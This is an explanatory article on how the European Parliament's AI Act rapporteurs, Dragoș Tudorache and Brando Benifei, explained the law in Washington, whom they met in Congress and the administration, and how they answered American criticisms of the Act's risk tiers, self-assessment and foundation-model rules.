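# The European Parliament's AI Act rapporteurs in Washington and their talks with Congress

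## Who were the rapporteurs, and what law were they explaining?

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The law sorts uses of AI by risk and sets obligations for the riskier ones. Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Dragoș Tudorache of Romania and Brando Benifei of Italy, led Parliament's work on it as rapporteurs. They travelled to Washington while the EU was still negotiating the text, and again just after Parliament had adopted it, to explain the law and hear what Congress and the Biden administration planned to do about AI.

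### The two men and what they could promise

Tudorache and Benifei were both rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft Parliament's position on a bill and negotiate for it. The AI Act had two because two committees shared it. Tudorache came from the civil liberties committee and was a vice-president of the liberal group, Renew Europe. Benifei came from the internal market committee and sat with the centre-left Socialists and Democrats.

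Tudorache is a lawyer and does not claim technical knowledge of AI. According to his OECD profile, *Dragoș Tudorache*, he began his career as a judge, held legal posts with international missions in Kosovo, and served in the Romanian government between 2015 and 2017, including at the communications and interior ministries. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he traced his work on AI to an article he had read as interior minister about how AI would change the work of government. After entering Parliament in 2019, he pushed for a special committee on AI, chaired it, and then put himself forward as rapporteur when the Commission's proposal arrived. The CSIS transcript, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, is undated, but he refers to the Czech Republic as holding the Council's rotating presidency,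 which places the event in the second half of 2022.

He also sat on Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. Benifei, who is in his third term, now chairs that delegation, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Brando Benifei MEP*.

A rapporteur has considerable power inside Parliament but little outside it. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the rapporteur drafts the report, speaks for Parliament on the bill and leads its team in talks with the other institutions. Those talks are unavoidable because Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both accept the same text for it to become law. They usually reach agreement in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Commission also attends.

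*Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes how Parliament controls its negotiators. Parliament gives them a mandate before they start. MEPs from the other political groups, known as shadow rapporteurs, can join the team, and after each trilogue the rapporteur or the chair reports back to the committee. Any deal is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council have approved it. Tudorache told his CSIS audience that MEPs had "a carte blanche" to rewrite the Commission's text, provided a majority of the political groups supported the result.

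An American official who disliked a clause could learn from either rapporteur where the text stood and what he personally would fight for, but neither could promise that the clause would be removed. Persuasion became harder once a trilogue deal existed, since any amendment by the full Parliament would, as Del Monte notes, force a new negotiation with the Council.

A rapporteur could not commit the EU to an agreement with the United States. Under Article 218 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the Council authorises negotiations with foreign states and concludes the resulting agreements. According to *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements* (Mańko, 2024), Parliament can give or refuse consent to agreements in the fields where it makes law with the Council, and MEPs may sit in on the talks as observers. Parliament does, however, treat visits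 and conversations as a normal part of its work abroad. It calls them parliamentary diplomacy, and the Washington trips are best understood as an example.

### The timetable

Tudorache told the CSIS audience that he expected Parliament and the Council to each settle a position by the end of 2022 and trilogues to start in January 2023. He hoped the law would be finished by the end of 2023. The Council met his timetable, adopting its position in December 2022, according to Chambers and Partners' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

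Parliament ran about half a year late. The two committees approved a draft mandate in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The negotiators then made up the lost time. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) announced a political deal on 8 December 2023, after a final 37-hour trilogue. Parliament held its last vote in March 2024, approving the Act by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions.

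The authority of a rapporteur's statements therefore depended a lot on the date of the visit. In 2022 Tudorache was describing the Commission's proposal and the amendments he hoped to pass. From June 2023 he and Benifei could speak for a text that a large majority of Parliament had backed, and from December for one that the Council's negotiators had also accepted.

### The risk pyramid

At CSIS, Tudorache described the law as a pyramid, with the uses the EU would ban at the tip. He named AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, and biometric identification in public spaces (such as live facial recognition), with some exceptions for law enforcement. MEPs were also adding predictive policing, the use of software to forecast who will offend or where, to the list of bans.

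The next tier down covers high-risk uses, which are listed in an annex to the law. Anyone who puts such a system on the market must document it, enter it in a European database and explain to the user how it works. Tudorache stressed that being on the list did not make a system bad ("it's not bad AI"). The list was put in an annex so that the EU could keep updating it as the technology changed. Below that is a smaller tier for uses that carry only a duty of transparency, with deepfakes as the usual example. Everything else is in the bottom tier, which Tudorache put at "80 to 90 percent of all AI" and said would escape regulation.

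Tudorache introduced that number with "let's say" and cited no study for it, and later in the conversation his interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, rounded it up to 90 percent. It is presumably a share of applications, which makes it a poor guide to how much commercially important AI the law would reach, since a bank may run a hundred trivial models and one that decides who gets a loan.

A system's risk category depends mainly on its purpose. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because employment is on the high-risk list. Its seller must assess and reduce the program's risks, keep logs of its use, make sure it is accurate and provide for human oversight, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. A rejected applicant can complain and ask for an explanation of the decision.

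Before any of this, the hiring tool has to go through a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. Under the position that Parliament adopted in June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024), providers of most stand-alone systems do this check themselves. Outside certifiers are involved in assessing remote biometric identification systems and systems that infer personal characteristics from biometric data, such as emotion recognition, where the law does not ban them. The seller of an ordinary hiring tool would therefore assess its own product, mark it as compliant, and be free to sell it across the EU. It would need a new assessment after an unplanned change that could create a new unacceptable risk and significantly affect compliance, but not after changes it had planned for and covered in the first assessment, including the system's continued learning.

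Tudorache firmly supported self-assessment, arguing that using an outside body adds costs and that the law should burden companies as little as possible. He acknowledged that other MEPs wanted third-party checks because they gave a better guarantee of compliance. Both positions seem reasonable, and the choice probably depends on how much one trusts a company to find fault with a product it is about to sell.

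Allen gave the example of software that inspects metal parts for rust, with the work split among three companies: one writes general-purpose image recognition software, another adapts it to recognise rust, and a factory uses the result. Allen guessed that the law would apply to the second company. Tudorache agreed with the principle, saying that responsibility falls on whoever gives the AI a risky purpose and brings it to market. But he said the law would apply to none of the three in this case, because inspecting parts for rust affects no individual's interests and uses no personal data.

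He said that he was "fighting to introduce such a filter" for industrial AI. The text of June 2023 contains a much weaker version of the idea than an exemption. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) calls for "a predictable and proportionate environment for low-risk industrial solutions". Allen had mentioned a power plant as a possible customer for the rust detector, and Parliament's list of high-risk systems included safety components in the supply of electricity. If the plant relied on the detector to keep the supply safe, the same software might well count as high-risk. If someone retrained the underlying image recognition to read the emotions of employees, that use would be banned.

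### Foundation models and ChatGPT

Rules based on a system's purpose are hard to apply to a system that has no particular purpose. When Tudorache spoke at CSIS, he could say that a company which only wrote the underlying code, and left others to train and use it, was "regulation free". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had millions of users and could draft cover letters or screen them, but OpenAI had not chosen either use as its purpose.

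The Commission had written its proposal well before this. According to Roll Call's *Europe’s approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US*, some in Parliament wanted to leave generative AI out of the law, and others wanted to class it as high-risk, with all the duties that follow. OpenAI and Google lobbied European governments against the high-risk label, arguing that the technology itself was not dangerous, though people could misuse it.

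Parliament chose a separate set of duties. Roll Call describes them as an annex, but in the European Parliament's adopted text they form an article of their own, 28b. It covers providers of foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data that can serve many purposes. Before release, a provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document the risks it could not remove;
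- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved in the evaluation;
- write documentation good enough for companies building on the model to meet their own duties;
- register the model in the EU database.

Further duties covered energy use and quality management. All the duties applied to open-source models too, although Parliament exempted many other open-source components from the law.

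Providers of generative AI would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

According to the recitals, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has little control over how that model was developed, and usually little bargaining power, so leaving every duty with that company would be unfair and perhaps futile. Parliament also stated that these rules did not make foundation models high-risk systems. It conceded that expertise in assessing them was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still under development. Article 28b was thus a compromise between the two camps, and it partly reflected the fact that nobody yet knew how to certify such a model.

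The December 2023 deal kept the idea in a different form. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and sets transparency duties for all of them, including technical documentation and summaries of training content. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the press release on the deal, lists heavier duties for the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk": model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), cybersecurity, and reports to the Commission on serious incidents and energy efficiency.

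### The American starting point

The United States had nothing comparable to the AI Act in early 2023, as Congress had passed no general statute on AI. Allen told Tudorache at CSIS that federal rules on AI came from the executive branch and varied by sector, with the Department of Transportation handling self-driving vehicles and the Treasury perhaps handling AI in finance. The previous administration had told agencies to regulate with a light touch.

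The Biden administration could point to two non-binding documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House issued in October 2022, set out principles for automated systems, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. Alexander Macgillivray, then principal deputy US chief technology officer, spoke about both documents at a privacy conference in April 2023 where Benifei was also a speaker. LaCasse reports in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices* that Macgillivray thought the US and the EU were pursuing broadly similar policies, but that American rules would have to take account of how much innovation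 was happening in the US.

American companies still faced legal limits on their use of AI. At the same conference Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, argued that existing law already covered AI and that "there is no AI carveout." He cited the federal statutes against discrimination in employment, lending and housing. An American employer whose hiring software rejected applicants because of their race could face a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, just as if a manager had rejected them. But the claim would come after the harm, and no federal law specific to AI required the seller to check the software beforehand. Several states and cities were working on AI rules of their own.

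## Which visits took place, and whom did they meet?

Tudorache went to Washington at least five times while he worked on the AI Act: in November 2021, September 2022, May 2023, September 2023 and March 2024. Benifei's only documented trip there in those years was for a privacy conference in April 2023, and the two are not known to have been there together. Tudorache told a reporter about his meetings on some of his trips. For others, the only evidence is an organiser's invitation or agenda, which does not confirm that the planned events took place.

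### First contacts, 2020 to 2022

Tudorache's dealings with Congress began with a call to Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat with a doctorate in mathematics, to ask how American policymakers thought AI would affect workers, industry and society. McNerney co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal group of House members interested in AI. Roll Call interviewed both men in 2023, and Tudorache recalled making contact in 2021. A June 2023 Washington Post article, which Gulf News reprinted, seems to put the call in 2020. But the article gives that year for the EU's growing efforts to regulate AI before it mentions the call, so the date may not apply to the call. The 2021 date is slightly better supported, though it rests on Tudorache's memory.

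The caucus was a small audience. McNerney told the Post that he had trouble getting colleagues to come, and that a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the House's 435 members. He told Roll Call that lawmakers and their staff had shown a "tremendous amount of interest" in learning about AI, but that attendance fell considerably after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The interest may have been strong within a small group. McNerney had sponsored a bill to bring AI expertise into government agencies, a version of which passed the House in 2020 but did not pass the Senate.

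Tudorache led the earliest documented visit, on 1–4 November 2021, as chair of Parliament's special committee on AI. Mangin's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation* reports that six MEPs from the committee discussed AI and the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for the European Commission and the US administration that had been running for about a month. Tudorache said the group had looked for "areas of potential regulatory convergence". Common technical standards for AI also came up, according to Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021).

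It is much less clear whom the six MEPs met. Mangin refers to "American counterparts", and a notice IEU Monitoring published for Tudorache's press briefing the following week is no more specific. Mangin does not name the other five MEPs, so Benifei could have been among them.

Members of Parliament other than the rapporteurs also discussed the Act in Washington. Seven members of the civil liberties committee, on which Tudorache sat, visited from 23 to 26 May. The year was evidently 2022, since they met Alvaro Bedoya as a newly appointed member of the Federal Trade Commission. They explained the work on the AI Act and also met representatives of Congress and several federal departments. European Interest's *EU-U.S. relations in justice and home affairs* lists the full delegation, which included neither Tudorache nor Benifei.

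Tudorache was back in Washington by 21 September 2022, when the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was due to host him for an hour at its headquarters. The Chamber's notice, *Roundtable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act with MEP Dragos Tudorache* (2022), listed the topics as the bill's timetable, its enforcement, how companies could contribute, and where EU and American plans might conflict. The conversation was off the record.

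Tudorache's public talk at CSIS, also from the second half of 2022, was probably part of the same trip as the Chamber event. Both may have taken place on one day, with the Chamber in the morning and CSIS in the afternoon, but this is a guess. Much of the CSIS talk covered the basics. After Allen joked that some people in Washington understood nothing outside Congress, the Supreme Court and the White House, Tudorache explained the EU's lawmaking procedure from the beginning.

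Neither event is evidence that he met a member of Congress. He very likely did meet some in these years, because he later described his early attempts on Capitol Hill to explain the EU's thinking. McNerney is the only person identified in connection with those attempts.

### Benifei at the privacy summit, April 2023

On his 2023 trip, Benifei spoke at the Global Privacy Summit, the annual Washington conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His session on 4 April covered American and European approaches to governing AI, and Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP hosted it. He told the audience that AI systems already in use across Europe complicated regulation.

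Alexander Macgillivray, the deputy US technology chief, may have been on the same panel. LaCasse quotes him at length on how American and EU policy compare, which was the session's subject, but does not say in which session he spoke. Several officials addressed other parts of the summit, including Deirdre Mulligan, then a deputy to the US chief technology officer, who spoke at an all-day workshop on AI governance. Benifei and Macgillivray therefore spoke at the same conference, but it is not clear that they debated each other.

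Benifei also joined a panel on the EU's new data laws, including the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at the 2023 IAPP Global Privacy Summit* (2023), the other speakers were the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and a European Commission official. The panel let American privacy lawyers hear from three EU institutions in Washington, but it was not a negotiation with the US government.

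There is no known report of Benifei meeting a member of Congress in 2023. Accounts of the summit cover only what happened on stage, so he may have had unreported meetings on Capitol Hill. He might have had another opportunity when his internal market committee planned a visit to Washington from 30 October to 2 November. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Week Ahead 30 October* (2023) announced meetings with members of Congress, federal officials, NGOs and think tanks, with AI among the subjects, but it was an advance notice and listed no names. Benifei would have been an obvious choice for the delegation, but trilogues on the Act were under way, which gave him good reason to stay in Brussels.

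By contrast, his later role is well documented. He led a delegation to meet members of Congress in April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs travel to Washington DC to discuss transatlantic relations with US counterparts*.

### Tudorache and the Altman briefing, May 2023

Tudorache visited in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release. The Post reported that he saw "a tumult of activity around AI" and attended a bipartisan briefing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Tudorache told the paper that there was "a different mood."

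He was in the United States that month on other business. He was one of seven members of Parliament's foreign affairs committee who visited Washington and Wisconsin from 15 to 18 May, according to the European Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee MEPs conclude visit to Washington D.C. and Wisconsin* (2023). The delegation met members of Congress and officials from the State and Defense departments to discuss Ukraine, China, energy security and information manipulation. Parliament's summary of the trip contains nothing about AI or Altman.

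Tudorache most likely added the briefing to the committee's programme. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, in the middle of the delegation's visit, and the Post reported that he also held private meetings and a dinner with lawmakers that month. The Post did not say which occasion Tudorache attended or who else was there. Tudorache may have made a separate trip later in May, but there is no sign of one.

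The European Parliament's *MEPs travel to Japan to look into AI developments and regulation* (2023) lists Benifei in a delegation to Tokyo and Kyoto from 15 to 19 May. Parliament's official AI mission that week was therefore to Japan, and the rapporteur who heard Altman in Washington had come with a foreign policy delegation.

### What had changed in Congress

In the spring of 2023, members of Congress who had ignored the AI caucus began to crowd into briefings. The House Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, arranged one in April with professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, organised briefings for all senators, and by June his office had consulted close to 100 outside experts. Senator Jacky Rosen, a former computer programmer, left one June session early and said that some lawmakers there had asked how AI learns and where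 its data comes from. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that Congress did not know "what the hell it's doing in this area."

That month, Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy objectives with no draft law. He promised hearings and a series of "AI Insight Forums" that would bring experts to the Senate and eventually lead to legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). In the House, McCarthy asked an informal group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican trained in computer science, to develop ideas.

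Schumer held the nine closed forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich as co-hosts. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough to address AI. Committees still held four hearings on it in the week of the first forum alone, according to Axios (2023).

Tudorache arrived the following week. He told Axios that he was seeing "people in Congress that are working on AI", as well as the White House and the State Department. He gave no names, so it is unclear whether he met Schumer or any of the co-hosts.

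The interview is the best evidence of how his reception had changed. He said that on his early visits he had tried to explain why the EU thought AI was urgent, but he "was not necessarily fully understood or heard up on the Hill." Now he found "a driving energy in Congress that I never saw before", and he dated the change to the previous nine months. Nine months before late September 2023 was roughly the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He told Roll Call that only a "handful of lawmakers" in the United States had been concerned about AI until ChatGPT came out.

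One visitor told Axios that the Senate was having the kinds of conversations that Parliament had had three years before. The dates fit, because his special committee had started work in September 2020. But this was his impression, and he had an interest in it, since a Congress that was catching up made the EU look far-sighted. His comparison also leaves out that, while the MEPs were educating themselves, the Commission was already preparing the bill they would amend. The senators had some bills from individual colleagues but no government draft of a general AI law.

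Others did, however, independently record the activity in Congress that he described, though it is harder to say how deep it went. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 127 attendees across the first seven forums, 13 of them from labour unions, and listed the senators who came to the later sessions. Besides the four hosts, two senators attended the eighth forum, on risk and "doomsday scenarios", and five attended the ninth, on national security. Those totals of six and nine senators out of 100 are not dramatically better than McNerney's 18 or 20 out of 435.

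Those numbers probably understate the interest a little, because both forums took place on the same day, near the end of a long series, and congressional staff filled the room at the eighth. Still, the numbers suggest that interest in learning about AI had spread faster than willingness to attend an afternoon session. After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in" and say what they wanted to work on.

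### The German Marshall Fund tour, March 2024

Tudorache's next documented visit came within days of Parliament's final vote on the Act. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation, took a group of MEPs to Washington and then to either Texas or California between 17 and 23 March 2024. In his invitation to another MEP on the tour, Bosacker (2023) wrote that American audiences would benefit from greater insight into the EU's "regulatory advances" and that the organisers would pay all costs. He expected about eighteen MEPs, but according to the GMF's *Transatlantic Technology Exchange*, twelve took part.

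The tour's agenda is on the European Parliament's website, under Tudorache's MEP number. The delegation list at the back includes him for Washington and Sacramento but does not include Benifei. The agenda is by far the most detailed record of any of the visits, with times, rooms and names, but the organisers wrote it beforehand and warned that meetings could change. It needs checking against later accounts, chiefly the German Marshall Fund's *Tech Policy in Transition*, which covers the Washington leg, and a short report by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024).

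| Date | Planned meeting | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Rebecca Slaughter, Federal Trade Commission | None found |
| 18 March | Deirdre Mulligan, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Photo caption |
| 18 March | Shawn Powers, State Department bureau for cyberspace and digital policy | None found |
| 19 March | Staff of Senators Marsha Blackburn (Republican), Ron Wyden and Mark Warner (Democrats) | Partial: mention of staffers, without names |
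| 19 March | Dinner with Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) and Representatives Don Beyer, Kathy Castor, Hank Johnson and Deborah Ross (Democrats) | None found |
| 20 March | Representative Bob Latta (Republican) | None found |
| 20 March | Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Photo caption |
| 21 March | Lunch at the California Chamber of Commerce, Sacramento | Host's report, which names Tudorache |

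The captions identify Lieu and Mulligan but none of the MEPs, so they prove that the delegation met the two Americans but make it only likely that Tudorache did. He was certainly on the tour, because CalChamber named him among the guests at the Sacramento lunch. The organisers' summary of the tour mentions "members of Congress" in the plural, so the delegation must have met at least one member besides Lieu, either at one of the unconfirmed meetings or at a different one.

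The dinner on 19 March matters most for the AI Act, but it is also one of the least certain meetings. It was the only event with members of Congress devoted to AI policy, including the role of regulation in encouraging innovation. The organisers had set aside Lieu's 45 minutes for the overlap between California's digital policy and federal policy, although he co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI. Latta's half hour was for data flows, online speech and a general comparison of digital rules.

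The guest list suited the dinner's purpose. Rounds had co-hosted Schumer's forums. Beyer was vice-chair of the AI caucus that McNerney had once struggled to fill, and was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. The list also included Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the new US AI Safety Institute, and Allen, who had interviewed Tudorache at CSIS and spoken at the ninth Insight Forum. The organisers listed Rounds and four representatives as participants, but the dinner was private and no later account records who came, so it is unconfirmed whether Tudorache dined with them.

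In Sacramento, the organisers planned meetings with five state legislators and with officials responsible for Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI. The topics for the meeting with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, included bias in automated decisions. The lunch with the business lobby followed, and its topics included AI.

Tudorache's standing in Washington had risen by then. An opinion piece in the Washington Post that March called him "the smartest politician on AI", according to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*. Three or four years earlier, he had been phoning a very small caucus.

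The mood on Capitol Hill was less encouraging than it had been in September. At nearly all their Washington meetings, the MEPs discussed President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the previous October, and asked whether a new president might reverse it. They also asked which technology bills were most likely to pass. Members had introduced 315 bills on science, technology and communications in that Congress, and staffers were pessimistic about all of them. According to the German Marshall Fund, one speaker joked that a bill had to concern China or children even to get through committee. Two bills aimed at China, one to force the sale of TikTok and the other to restrict data brokers, became law a month later, but neither was a law on AI.

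## What did Americans object to, and how did the rapporteurs answer?

There is little sign that the Americans who publicly criticised the AI Act raised their objections with the rapporteurs. Chuck Schumer spoke to reporters, Representative Jay Obernolte to a trade group, and Jerry McNerney to Roll Call. Gregory Allen of CSIS questioned Tudorache in person, but his main criticism appeared in Roll Call about a year later. Only Schumer got a direct reply, because an Axios reporter asked Tudorache for one. For the others, the closest thing to an answer is a rapporteur's remark on another occasion or the text of the law.

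### "Too fast"

On 13 September 2023, after the first of his AI Insight Forums, Schumer said that legislating too fast could "ruin things" and added, "The EU went too fast, now they have to pull back", according to Axios. He said an American law would take more than days or weeks but should not take years.

Tudorache rejected both parts of the remark when Axios interviewed him the following week. "We didn't go back and revise," he said, and he thought the EU had moved "just in time".

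Schumer did not explain what retreat he had in mind, but the EU was under pressure to make one. Singh (2023) noted in *US Senate's Schumer* that more than 160 executives, from companies as different as Renault and Meta, had signed a letter against the draft. But Parliament had just extended the law to foundation models, so Tudorache was right as of September 2023. "Just in time" is more generous to the EU, since the Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and MEPs had to add rules for such models halfway through. Still, they added them before the law took effect, so no company had to comply with the outdated version.

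Schumer's remark has held up better as a forecast. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to give companies more time to meet the high-risk rules and to align the Act more closely with the EU's laws for particular sectors, according to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on the amending law on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). A later deadline is only a limited pullback, and it came almost three years after Schumer spoke. His own timetable had also slipped by then. In June 2026 the best prospect for a major federal AI law was still a discussion draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

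The "too fast" objection was a version of an older American complaint that Europeans know how to regulate but not how to innovate. Allen had raised this "classic criticism" with Tudorache at CSIS in 2022. Tudorache replied that precise definitions and exceptions would help companies know when the law did not apply to them. He emphasized regulatory sandboxes most, in which a company tests a product with the regulator before selling it. For example, a developer of credit-risk software for banks might not know whether the software counted as high-risk. In a sandbox, the developer could find out and correct mistakes without penalty. Tudorache wanted sandboxes at national, regional and city level, so that a young engineer could use one as easily as a large company.

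He also disliked the Commission's plan to leave enforcement to national authorities. Companies had faced different interpretations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in different countries, and he feared the same from 27 AI regulators. He proposed a single European AI centre instead. The Act did set up an AI Office inside the Commission, but national authorities kept much of the work of policing high-risk products, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*.

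### Obernolte's "permission slip"

Roll Call reported in 2023 that Obernolte told an audience at TechNet, a technology trade group, that anyone outside the low-risk category would need "essentially a license, a permission slip from the government to use AI". Tudorache had addressed the same point earlier, when he defended self-assessment at CSIS.

The final Act mostly follows his preference. As in Parliament's text, providers of most listed systems certify their own systems. Kaminski and Selbst describe two exceptions. Providers of permitted biometric systems need an outside body to check their systems unless they follow published standards. Where AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, the provider follows the procedure in that law, which often requires an outside check.

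A provider can even decide that its system is not high-risk although the use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human decision. No authority reviews the provider's assessment in advance, but the provider has to document it and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, which would probably rule out most software that ranks job applicants.

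So in most cases the company itself certifies that its system complies. Obernolte also overstated how many companies needed a permission slip. A deepfake generator, for example, is not low-risk in the Act's terms, but it carries only a duty of transparency. The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. A business that only uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, but it does not have to ask anyone for permission. Under the Act, the police do generally need approval from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in public.

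Obernolte's complaint is stronger as a point about cost. A company cannot legally sell a high-risk system until it has done the assessment, which requires a quality management system with thirteen elements, technical documentation, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. For a small firm, this may not feel much different from applying for a licence. European scholars and activists, by contrast, argued that self-assessment showed too little concern for fundamental rights, and the EU's data protection authorities asked unsuccessfully for third-party checks.

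Obernolte also asked whether a company that retrained a licensed system would need a new licence. The final law kept the substance of the answer in Parliament's text of June 2023. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the provider of a system that keeps learning planned for the change in advance, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. The rule applies even if the existing customer keeps using the system, according to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

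Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks written job applications. It needs no new assessment to update the tool every month with new applications, if its original assessment described those updates. It very likely needs one if it retrains the tool to score video interviews. The word "substantial" leaves room for argument about cases between these two.

Obernolte seems to object to the EU's use of a single law for every sector, not to official permission itself. He later argued for regulating AI sector by sector and, in support, pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration had "already issued thousands of permits" for the use of AI, according to MeriTalk.

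### Models without a fixed use

Allen had a more fundamental objection to the law, which sorted AI systems by purpose. He told Roll Call that regulating applications made sense for most of the previous decade, when a system trained to recognise cats was useless for anything else. ChatGPT was hard to place in such a law because it could "dispense medical advice or write a screenplay".

Allen's criticism seems correct when applied to the Commission's original design. Kaminski and Selbst reach the same conclusion about the finished law. They argue that its core assumes one company builds a system and another uses it for a particular purpose, which does not hold for general-purpose AI. But Parliament had adopted separate duties for foundation models in June 2023, before Allen's comments appeared, and the final Act kept separate rules for such models (EU-OSHA, 2024).

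Tudorache had moved away from his 2022 view that underlying code was "regulation free". A year later he told Axios that "we simply cannot afford not to bring in regulation also for those models".

The separate rules do not close the gap entirely. If a company builds a medical advice service on someone else's model, the law can judge the service by its medical purpose. A person who privately asks a general chatbot about chest pain also gives it a medical purpose, but the Act does not regulate people who use AI in a personal capacity. The duties on the model's developer probably still help that person, though only indirectly.

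### What the Biden administration wrote

Allen thought that rules for applications would not cover the models themselves. The Biden administration had the opposite concern, that the EU would impose too many requirements on models, and wanted the rules to focus on how people used them.

The administration was friendly in public. Alexander Macgillivray described American and EU policies as broadly similar, and told the April 2023 privacy summit that future American rules should not stifle innovation that stayed within frameworks such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to LaCasse. At the same summit, Benifei also hoped that the Act would not hold back machine learning, and he did not want to add to the burden on systems already in use. But he said the EU would legally require "further verifications on data governance" for high-risk systems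 before they could enter its market.

The administration's written comments were much more critical. In October 2022 it sent the Commission and officials in some EU capitals a non-paper, an unofficial document that diplomats use to float positions. According to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022), the non-paper repeated much of the feedback the US had sent EU lawmakers that March. The rapporteurs may well have seen the March comments, but the October ones concerned the Council's draft, not Parliament's.

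The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) praises the EU's "thoughtful architecture" but asks for changes to much of it. The Americans thought the definition of AI was too broad because it included simple programs that follow hand-written rules. Tudorache was sympathetic. At CSIS he said the EU should stay as close as possible to definitions its partners already used, such as that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

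The two sides disagreed more seriously about the high-risk list. The US wanted regulators to assess each system individually, considering the sources of threat, the system's vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of any harm. It also wanted companies to be able to appeal. A list is cruder, but it lets a company check whether its system counts as high-risk before spending anything on an assessment. The final Act keeps the list but includes an opt-out for systems that pose no significant risk, which partly adopts the American approach.

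The administration warned that full risk-management duties for general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier might not know what its customers did with the model. Parliament accepted part of this reasoning when it kept foundation models out of the high-risk category, but still gave their developers duties because downstream companies also knew too little.

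Some requests concerned trade and security. The US wanted American standards bodies to help write the technical standards, and it asked the EU to delete or define the phrase "digital sovereignty". It warned that many American agencies would probably stop sharing the results of sensitive AI systems with European governments if they had to disclose how the systems worked. That March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) also objected to the draft's treatment of general-purpose AI, the breadth of its high-risk category and regulators' access to source code.

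Benifei answered the charge of protectionism much later, on a visit to the US in September 2025. He said the rules applied to developers everywhere, "in the U.S., in China, in Japan, in the EU", according to a press release from his host, RegulatingAI (2025). His reply addressed the complaint about discrimination but not the American worry about who writes the standards, a job the Act gives to European standards organisations. A company that follows their standards can presume that it complies with the law.

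The US also feared the rules might take effect before there were enough accredited certifiers. The standards were still unfinished when Kaminski and Selbst wrote their guide, and the EU has since extended the deadlines for high-risk systems.

The State Department's 2023 comments bore more directly on the rapporteurs' work, because they dealt mostly with Parliament's text. Bloomberg's *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns* describes an analysis with line-by-line edits that American officials had shared with European counterparts in the preceding weeks. TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns*, dated 6 October 2023, places the sharing around the time of Tudorache's September visit. He told Axios that he was seeing the State Department on that trip, but did not say whether anyone there showed him the analysis or discussed it with him.

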